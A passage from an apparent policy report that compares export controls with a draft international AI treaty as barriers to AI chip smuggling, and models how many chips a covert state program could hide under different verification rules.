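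The database would be cheap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates a registry of owners and locations as highly feasible within a year, and Grunewald and Fist note that large sellers probably track most of this information already. Checks and delays would cost more. If the world's stock tripled to 20 million H100e in 2025, about 13 million were new, and the draft treaty would have required approval before any of those chips moved. The draft presumes approval for transfers between members, but a two-week wait would still burden companies that are short of chips.

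The parties would also have to trust whoever keeps the records. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China could each veto decisions by the technical body that runs the registry. The veto might persuade both to join, but either could also use it to protect itself. Each side could keep a full copy of the sealed entries, so that nobody could alter old entries unnoticed.

Copies of the registry don't help if the original entry is false. When Nvidia, an American company, sells a chip to a buyer in China, inspectors can compare the buyer's declaration with Nvidia's records. But if a Chinese factory makes the chip for a Chinese data center, all the records come from companies that the Chinese government can instruct, so inspectors can rely only on their own counts.

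## Export controls and treaty rules compared as barriers to a black market

A registry can show that a chip is missing, but someone then needs the legal power and staff to look for it. American export controls give that job to one agency with about 300 enforcement positions. A treaty could divide that job among many governments, including the one that receives the chips, but that government may be cheating.

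The table compares the American rules with the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

| | US export controls | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to obey | Anyone who handles the chips, in any country | Member governments and everyone under their laws |
| Chips covered | Advanced chips going to certain countries or users | AI chips everywhere, except lots of up to 16 H100e |
| Resale where the buyer lives | Legal in China | Forbidden without approval |
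| Who may inspect | American officials, if the host government agrees | Foreign inspectors with a right of access |
| What third countries gain by helping | Continued access to American chips | Security, and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses |
| After a violation | Fines, prison, blacklisting | Sanctions and visa bans, then possibly disruption of the project |

Export controls don't cover sales within the United States, and smugglers have already used this gap. The draft treaty would close it, but the United States would have to admit foreign inspectors to its own data centers, which enforcing export controls has never required.

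### American enforcement

Grunewald and Fist put BIS's 2024 budget for export enforcement at $55 million and estimated that chip smugglers could spend over fifteen times as much on their operations as BIS could on enforcing the chip controls. BIS reportedly had only two in-house Mandarin speakers in May 2024.

The budget has grown since. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions in fiscal 2026. If the two figures cover the same activities, the budget more than doubled in two years. The $122 million is only about 1.4 percent of the value of the chips that smugglers brought into China in 2025, using Epoch AI's estimate of 280,000 chips and a price of $31,000 each. The unit also polices exports of many other goods, from firearms to aircraft parts. Kessler said its officials had "more cases and leads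 than they can handle".

For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the administration requested $450 million for the agency, including $301 million for its enforcement unit. The unit would grow to 669 positions, and the number of enforcement officials abroad would rise from 25 to 65.

| Fiscal year | Requested for BIS | Granted |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | – | $191 million |
| 2026 | $313 million | $235 million |
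| 2027 | $450 million | No full-year budget yet; the 2026 rate continues |

The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026) would provide the full $450 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft of 12 November, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), would provide $414.2 million. Both would let BIS pay informers from this money. Neither is law, and the stopgap budget printed in the Congressional Record (2026) holds Commerce Department agencies to their 2026 rate until 11 December. *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027* (2026) reports a proposal for another stopgap. BIS therefore has none of the increase so far, although the November rule requires it to process license applications for five more countries.

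Rising fines are weak evidence that enforcement deters chip smugglers. Penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but the largest recent penalties Kessler lists fell on established companies, such as the equipment maker Applied Materials ($252 million) and the software company Cadence ($95 million). A shell company in Malaysia has little for BIS to collect. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick nevertheless told Congress that new agents would bring in far more in fines than they cost, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026).

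The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* lists eleven officers abroad, including the six in Asia mentioned earlier. The list is undated but probably older than Kessler's figure of 25 officials, which he did not break down by country. Dozens of countries have no officer, according to a bill described in Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025).

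The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks on buyers in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Officers stationed abroad did 88 percent of them, or about 150 each if there were 11 officers and 65 each if there were 25. The checks covered all kinds of controlled goods, and only 54 came before a licensing decision. Most sales of AI chips to Malaysia did not need a license at the time, so BIS had no chance to do a pre-license check on those buyers.

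### Singapore, Malaysia and other transit countries

Local police and customs officers can do things like open a container in a Malaysian port or arrest a company director in Singapore, which American officials can't. In October 2026 Malaysia intercepted servers with AI chips worth $12.2 million, which had arrived from one Asian country and were bound for another. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press story, says the paperwork described them as electric components. In 2025, under pressure from Washington, Malaysia had begun requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips.

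At $280,000 to $550,000 per server, the shipment contained roughly 180 to 350 chips, at most about a tenth of a percent of the number Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in 2025. But it shows that a transit country can catch servers that never enter the United States.

Malaysian police have been investigating since April 2025 whether smugglers used the country as a transit hub or worked through local companies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). In November 2026 the government also announced a review of AI chip shipments with help from customs, Alhadjri and Zain report in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026).

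On 1 December, Malaysia's trade minister asked the United States for the names of the companies importing advanced Nvidia chips, saying the authorities lacked proper records of chip customers (CNA, *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*, 2026). American officials may not have a complete list either, because most of these imports needed no license until November. Malaysia can check exporters who apply for a permit, but it can't easily find an importer that has sent its chips abroad without applying.

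Singapore has brought more cases to court. In July 2026 prosecutors charged four companies and several people in the fraud case described earlier, and the authorities had seized assets worth $56 million, presumably in Singapore dollars (Chua, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026). In November they charged a fifth person, a company director, in connection with 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). At eight chips each, those servers would contain about 7,300. Taiwan's prosecutors have charged nine people in a separate case.

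These governments are helping partly because they want to keep buying chips. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Malaysia has 117 approved data-center projects. Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that, even before the new license rule took effect, bankers said fear of American controls had stalled about half of the financing deals for upcoming data centers. A government in that position has a good reason to catch smugglers, but also a reason not to inspect too closely the data centers that depend on revenue from Chinese tenants.

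The United States has begun to put such cooperation into trade agreements. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, agreements with several countries require them to align their export controls with American ones and coordinate enforcement. These requirements are closer to treaty obligations, but they don't bind China.

### The case that a treaty would do better

A treaty would make the receiving government responsible for stopping the trade. Chinese customs officers held back legal H200s in 2026, which shows that China can block chips when it wants to. If customs treated smuggled B300s the same way and the police closed the dealers in Shenzhen, private smugglers would have far more trouble.

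Under a treaty, inspectors could also search for chips where they end up, which American investigators can't do in China. Scher and colleagues propose challenge inspections, in which one party demands access to a suspected site. Even if these inspections rarely found anything, a government would have to keep its secret data center away from any place that foreign intelligence agencies might suspect.

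A treaty would also reduce the number of legal sellers. If it required approval for every transfer, the many small resellers who now supply front companies would lose most of their business, and a seller who supplied an unregistered buyer could hardly claim to have been deceived.

Third countries would have less reason to hesitate over enforcing a treaty than over enforcing American export controls. Malaysia now risks offending China if it helps the United States stop chip smuggling, and losing American chips if it doesn't. Its choice would be easy if it believed that both powers wanted the smuggling stopped.

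### The case that a treaty would do worse

Under a treaty, the buyer would be the government itself rather than a company it tolerates. The government could warn the secret site before inspectors arrived, refuse them visas or declare the building a military secret. Physical inspections can't make up for weak technology if the host government denies access.

Worldwide limits on AI would also create new demand for smuggled chips. Today, American companies can buy all the chips they can afford. Under the draft treaty, a company in California that wanted to train a large model would have the same reason to go to a smuggler as a company in Hangzhou. The 2025 ban on the H20 somewhat supports this worry, since sales of smuggled B200s in China jumped soon afterward. However, many companies would give up large-scale training rather than break the law in their own country. A cap on production would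 also leave fewer new chips to steal.

The coalition would have less to offer third countries if it restricted everyone's chips. Malaysia cooperates with Washington partly because it hopes to fill its data centers. A treaty that allowed only monitored use might still leave Malaysia with a useful industry, but probably a smaller one than it expects.

Treaty violations are also harder to punish than export-control violations. Under export controls, prosecutors can try a smuggler without his government's permission if they can arrest him. For a treaty, Scher and colleagues propose diplomatic pressure, sanctions and visa bans against violators, with stronger measures to disrupt a dangerous project if those fail. But the United States and China would lead the coalition, and neither would vote to punish itself. If one of them violated the treaty, the other would have to act alone and might have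 to give up the treaty to do so. It could easily decide to wait if the evidence were ambiguous, such as a few thousand missing chips.

A government that values the treaty has a much stronger reason to comply with it than a smuggler has to obey export controls. A smuggler who gets caught loses a shipment or goes to prison, but a government that gets caught could set off the AI race it joined the treaty to avoid.

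### Do leaky export controls mean a leaky treaty?

The record of US export controls is a reason to doubt that a treaty would prevent a black market in AI chips. The United States has tried to keep these chips out of China since 2022, but several hundred thousand have arrived anyway.

The smuggling took place under conditions that a working treaty would change. Resale was legal at the destination, transit countries did little to stop the smuggling until 2025, and BIS had at most a few dozen people abroad. The smuggling estimates therefore can't show how many chips would get through if someone policed the buyer's side of the border.

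Some evidence also suggests that enforcement matters even without Chinese help. People in the trade blamed the crackdown on smuggling for the jump in B300 prices in early 2026, although demand was growing too.

Skeptics reply, with good reason, that a treaty has to meet a much higher standard than export controls. Export controls can be useful even if some chips get through, because they make chips scarcer and more expensive for a whole industry. A treaty fails if one secret project gets enough chips. If a project needed 10,000 H100e in a year, that would be about 2 percent of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in 2025. A treaty could stop 95 percent of that flow and still leave more than enough for the project, if the government took most of what remained.

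Supporters of treaty rules can answer that the last few percent of chips are the hardest to get, because a covert program has to stay hidden for years from inspectors who are looking for it. No one has tested whether this is enough to stop such a program.

A treaty would probably allow much less smuggling than export controls do if inspectors can enter the country and the main transit states cooperate. It would lose most of this advantage if the host government could keep inspectors out. Even with inspections, the remaining smuggling could be enough for a covert program, so the failure of export controls is a reason not to rely on border checks and sellers' paperwork alone.

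### Using export-control tools for an agreement

Export controls already produce some of the records a treaty would need. Avellar and Grunewald point out that foreign data centers that BIS has approved in advance as "validated end users" must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Chip factories must also send BIS quarterly reports on some of the companies whose designs they make. Such reports might have drawn attention to the buyer behind the silicon TSMC made for Huawei.

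Avellar and Grunewald see export controls as a chance to test verification methods before an international agreement depends on them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that export controls keep AI chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments would have to take part in inspections. The draft treaty would keep export controls in force against countries that refused to join.

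The biggest obstacle to using these tools under a treaty is that the United States controls them. China is unlikely to let BIS officers inspect its data centers, or to send chips to an American embassy for checking. A joint body would have to take over this work, and the United States would have to give it records on American companies and submit its own chips to the same checks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

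Tests against smugglers may also create too much confidence that controls would work against states. After failing to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program, the International Atomic Energy Agency began to consider a wide range of information about each country. Inspectors of AI chips would need similarly broad information, including intelligence that governments are reluctant to share.

Export controls also give China a reason to make its own chips, which don't appear in American sellers' records. The longer the controls last, the larger the share of China's chips missing from those records is likely to become. China would probably demand looser controls as a condition of joining a treaty. Looser controls could help inspectors, because a company that can buy chips openly has less reason to buy them secretly through a Malaysian front company.

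Companies that already own smuggled chips would have to declare them too. This would give American prosecutors evidence of illegal exports, so an agreement would probably have to include an amnesty.

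## How many chips a covert program could obtain under different rules

A covert program could draw on chips that somebody bought before the rules began, new chips that it diverts before anyone stops the buying, and chips that leak from known data centers or from retirement. Its total is the sum of the three:

chips obtained = hidden old stock + (new chips per month × months before discovery) + leakage

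Nobody has measured these quantities under a treaty, and several inputs below are assumptions, so the results are illustrative. They are more useful for comparing rules than for predicting how many chips a particular country would get.

### What a late discovery costs

The number of new chips lost is the diversion rate times the delay before discovery. In the Supermicro case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that at least $510 million of servers went to China in about three weeks. At about $31,000 per chip, the price implied by Epoch AI's figures for the case, that is roughly 16,000 chips, or 780 a day.

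| Time until somebody stops the shipments | Chips gone |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 780 |
| 1 week | 5,500 |
| 2 weeks | 11,000 |
| 3 weeks or more | 16,000 (all of them) |

Monthly checks would have saved about 4 percent of the chips, averaged over all possible check dates, if officials had needed two weeks to confirm the problem and stop the shipments. There is a 30 percent chance that no check would have fallen within the 21 days, and if one had, most of the servers would have left before officials stopped the shipments. Daily checks would have saved 31 percent with the same two-week response and 88 percent with a two-day response, so frequent checks are of limited use if officials respond slowly.

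These figures assume that a diverted chip shows up as missing at the next check. In practice, detection would take longer because servers in storage can't respond to location checks. Supermicro's own audit took place in August, about three months after the burst. If the shipments had continued at the same pace until then, about 70,000 chips would have left.

A seller could also limit the loss by delivering in batches and waiting for each batch to reply from its declared site before sending the next. With batches of 2,000 chips, the buyer could divert 2,000 before deliveries stopped. Honest customers would wait longer for their servers, though, and the method fails if someone at the seller can override a hold on deliveries, as Liaw and Chang allegedly did.

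### Repeated orders

A buyer can split its purchases into many orders, but each order is another chance to get caught. Suppose officials catch and block each order with probability *p*, and the first catch ends the buying. The probability that exactly *k* orders succeed before the first catch is (1 − *p*)ᵏ × *p*, and the expected number is (1 − *p*) / *p*. The last column assumes orders of 2,400 chips, the size of the Malaysian broker's purchase described earlier.

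| Chance of blocking each order | Expected orders that succeed first | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 45,600 |
| 10% | 9 | 21,600 |
| 25% | 3 | 7,200 |
| 50% | 1 | 2,400 |
| 90% | 0.11 | about 270 |

Even a small chance of blocking each order makes a very large purchase difficult. A program that wants 100,000 chips needs 42 such orders. It has a 12 percent chance of completing all 42 if officials block 5 percent of orders, and only a 1 percent chance if they block 10 percent.

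*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites a target of about 90 percent for detecting significant diversions of nuclear material. Chip inspectors fall far short of that. The chance of blocking an order in time, *p*, is presumably much lower than even Epoch AI's median detection rate of 25 percent, because that rate includes smuggling that investigators discovered long after the chips had left.

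The formula also assumes that every order carries the same risk. Suppose half of a program's buying networks face a 5 percent risk per order and the other half face 50 percent. The networks complete an average of ten orders each before being caught, but putting their average risk of 27.5 percent into the formula gives only 2.6. Most of the chips come through the safest networks, such as one with an accomplice inside a server builder, so stricter checks on everyone else help less than the average risk would suggest.

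Getting caught does not always stop a buyer from trying again. After the seller in the Thai case stopped the first order, a second attempt under another Thai company's name also failed. A buyer that can start again twice will complete three times as many orders on average as one that cannot start again, unless investigators can link its new identity to the old one.

### Four sets of rules with the same inputs

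The comparison covers the two years after the rules begin. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, supports this choice of period. Parshall assumes that even under a treaty, hardware, algorithms and budgets would improve slowly, by 6, 50 and 3 percent a year respectively. At those rates, a training run longer than about 740 days isn't worth starting, because a run started later with better tools would overtake it.

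All four cases use the following inputs, with low and high values in parentheses:

- **Black-market stock:** 660,000 H100e (290,000 to 1.6 million), Epoch AI's estimate for China at the end of 2025.
- **New smuggling:** 480,000 H100e a year (189,000 to 1.29 million), Epoch AI's estimate for 2025.
- **The program's share of both:** 25 percent (10 to 50 percent), the shares used in the earlier illustration of state buying. The middle values give 165,000 H100e of old stock and 10,000 H100e a month of new chips.
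- **Known and retired chips:** 2 million H100e. This combines about 1.4 million that China imported legally or made itself, by ChinaTalk's count, with two million A100s that owners worldwide might retire in two years.

The figure for new smuggling equals about 3.6 percent of the computing capacity added worldwide in 2025, which is high by the standards of earlier forecasts. In the case most favorable to smugglers, CNAS (2023) expected them to bring about 4 percent of the world's AI chip output into China that year.

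The rules change the other inputs. Each set includes the measures in the rows above it.

| Rules | Old stock that stays hidden | Months of buying before discovery | Known and retired chips that leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present export controls | 100% | 24 (12–24) | 5% (1–10%) |
| Location checks on new chips | 100% | 12 (6–24) | 5% (1–10%) |
| Registry that covers installed chips | 50% (25–75%) | 9 (3–24) | 2.5% (0.5–5%) |
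| Registry with treaty inspections | 25% (10–50%) | 3 (1–24) | 0.5% (0.1–2.5%) |

These values are judgments. Under export controls, some schemes have run for almost three years, so the middle case assumes the program can buy for the whole period. In the other rows, the program uses three buying networks one after another, and investigators find each one after four months, three months or one month. The high value is always 24 months because investigators might never find a network.

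Location checks on new chips do not cover existing ones. A registry reveals some of those through sales records, but a government can still report false figures for its own data centers until inspectors visit them.

| Rules | Old stock | New purchases | Leakage | Total (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present export controls | 165,000 | 240,000 | 100,000 | 505,000 | 260,000–1.1 million |
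| Location checks on new chips | 165,000 | 120,000 | 100,000 | 385,000 | 210,000–820,000 |
| Registry that covers installed chips | 83,000 | 90,000 | 50,000 | 223,000 | 120,000–490,000 |
| Registry with treaty inspections | 41,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 81,000 | 39,000–290,000 |

Each range shows the lowest and highest totals when one input changes and the others stay at their middle values. The black-market stock and the yearly flow change together, since both depend on how much smuggling there has been.

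In the first three cases, the result depends most on the amount of smuggling. Varying that amount changes the total from 267,000 to 1.1 million under present export controls, from 220,000 to 820,000 with location checks, and from 122,000 to 490,000 with a registry. The program's share of the trade has the second-largest effect in all three cases. Better estimates of the existing black market would therefore narrow these results more than better estimates of how the rules work.

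Under treaty inspections, the number of chips a covert program obtains depends most on how long its buying goes undiscovered. The program gets 61,000 H100e if inspectors end the buying within a month and 290,000 if they never find it. One front company that stays undetected for two years could cancel much of what inspectors achieve elsewhere.

The true uncertainty is larger, because several inputs could be wrong in the same direction. Under treaty inspections, the program would get about 6,500 H100e if every input took its low value and 1.7 million if every input took its high value. The higher figure would mean that inspections had largely failed.

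The middle results still suggest an order of importance. Location checks on new chips cut the total by about a quarter, and adding a registry and then inspections brings the reduction to 84 percent. But if the host government kept inspectors out, the last case would be the same as the third, and the total would go back up to 223,000.

Whether a leak of 81,000 H100e is tolerable depends on what the treaty forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare four proposals whose limits on a single training run range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s could carry out 10²⁷ operations in two years. At that rate, even 39,000 H100e, the low end of the range with inspections, could exceed the loosest limit within about a year. These rules could make a covert program much smaller and slower without preventing it.

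### Published estimates of hidden chips

The most specific published estimate comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to monitor each other's AI development. The group recommends this plan, which it calls Plan A, but does not predict that it will happen. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, the group estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The other 1.5 percent would be about 300,000 of the roughly 20 million H100e in the world at the end of 2025.

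This estimate assumes that the search works well. Most chips are in very large data centers, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of Nvidia, TSMC and other companies. Rodriguez and Cox, describing the same plan, say that about 99 percent of AI computing capacity is in large data centers that governments could declare. This only partly supports the estimate, because governments may not declare all the chips in those data centers. Customer records may also name a shell company in Malaysia rather than the real buyer.

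Koopmanschap and Barten get a higher figure using only public information. They start with Epoch AI's data, which link 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips (evidently H100e) to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are in China and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for.

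They treat the million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound isn't strict, because a company can move chips to a secret site and still own them on paper. The figure also doesn't estimate how many chips governments would miss, since governments could demand records that Epoch AI can't see.

| Estimate | Share of world stock | H100e at the end of 2025 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
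| Astral Codex Ten, on Plan A | 1.5% | 300,000 | Two governments search together, with full customer records |
| Rodriguez and Cox, on Plan A | about 1% outside large data centers | 200,000 | Large sites get declared |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | about 5% | 1 million | Public information and some further tracing |
| Illustration above, with inspections | 0.4% | 81,000 | One country's program, mostly using smuggled chips |

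The first three figures are worldwide totals, so one country's program would probably have only part of each. But the hidden chips might not be spread evenly. If all 300,000 in the Plan A estimate were in China, they would be about 15 percent of the AI chips there.

A fixed percentage also means more chips as the world's stock grows. If the world had 60 million H100e when an agreement began, 1.5 percent would be 900,000. The hidden share might fall as new capacity goes into larger sites, but the hidden total could still rise.

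Supporters of Plan A worry less about a hidden stock of this size than supporters of a complete halt would. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a program with the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Under Plan A, the two countries would keep developing AI under supervision, and Rodriguez and Cox report that a covert project with smuggled chips couldn't keep pace. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the visible projects would stop advancing, so a covert project would not have to match their continued progress.

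The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, answers the objection that countries would cheat by pointing out that its proposed agreement would also forbid risky AI research, so a covert program would need secret researchers as well as secret chips. That makes the number of chips a less complete measure of danger. But the research ban wouldn't reduce how many chips the program could get, and the program could start with methods that are already public.

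### Finding the chips once they are running

Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to find most sites above about 10,000 H100e if nobody tries to conceal them. With active concealment, they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e, though they think the larger size would be difficult to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips if it already had the chips. The 81,000 H100e in the last case would fill about 16 such clusters if the chips were H100s.

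Parshall is more optimistic because electricity use reveals much smaller sites. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest the draft treaty would leave unregistered, draws about 26 kilowatts including cooling, about as much as 20 American homes. It also draws that power day and night, while most businesses use much less after closing. In one sample of 796 buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only 0.8 percent used power that steadily. A small cluster with its own electricity meter would therefore stand out.

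Utilities have found hidden users of this size before. In the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia stole about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates about 4,000 sites at the peak, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its network with what its meters recorded and cut the yearly theft by over 80 percent. At 16 H100s each, 4,000 sites would hold 64,000 chips. If a search for chips were as effective, up to a fifth of them, or nearly 13,000, might remain.

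Clusters are harder to find when they draw power from behind the meter of a large factory or office. Parshall estimates that, in many scenarios, finding them could take about as many physical inspections as the American workplace-safety agency carries out, around 30,000 a year. But a single site with 20,000 H100s would draw about 32 megawatts, and only around fifty industrial sites in the United States are large enough to hide that load.

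These results are based on American data and depend on investigators having access to grid readings. A government running a covert program could order its utilities to falsify those readings. It could also generate the power on site, which Parshall leaves for later work. Grid data would be very useful against a private company that defies its own government, but would help against a government mainly if inspectors had their own instruments.

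### How buyers would adapt

Buyers would probably respond to location checks on new chips by buying older ones. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that developers have kept using earlier generations to train leading models for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on the generation that includes the H100 and H200. A program limited to such chips could still train large models.

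This shift could remove most of the benefit of a rule that covers only new chips. In the illustration, location checks reduce the program's new purchases by 120,000 H100e over two years. If demand for unmonitored chips then raised the share leaking from known and retired stock from 5 to 10 percent, the program would gain another 100,000 H100e. Its total would be 485,000 H100e, compared with 505,000 under present export controls.

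A program could also buy more chips before the rules began. An extra year of purchases at the middle rate would add 120,000 H100e to the old stock. If treaty inspectors missed a quarter of those, the program would keep 30,000, as many as it could buy in the two years after the rules began. It could also use legal imports that the government didn't declare. If China ever received the nearly one million H200s that Tang and Tran mention, and the government left 5 percent out of its declaration, about 50,000 would be missing, though inspectors could look for them in Nvidia's sales records.

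Under a strict registry, a program might spread its chips over many sites that are each too small to require registration. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that the draft treaty didn't sufficiently address this threat. One response is to limit the memory of an unregistered cluster as well as its computing power. In the usual method of distributed training, each site has to hold a complete copy of the model, so a memory limit would force the program to train a smaller model, which needs more computation to reach the same performance. Using thousands of sites would also give inspectors more chances to discover the program.

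Ordinary computers and phones are a much less promising substitute. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful decentralized training run so far was about 0.1 percent the scale of a leading model and still used AI chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. A government could hardly enlist that many devices in secret.
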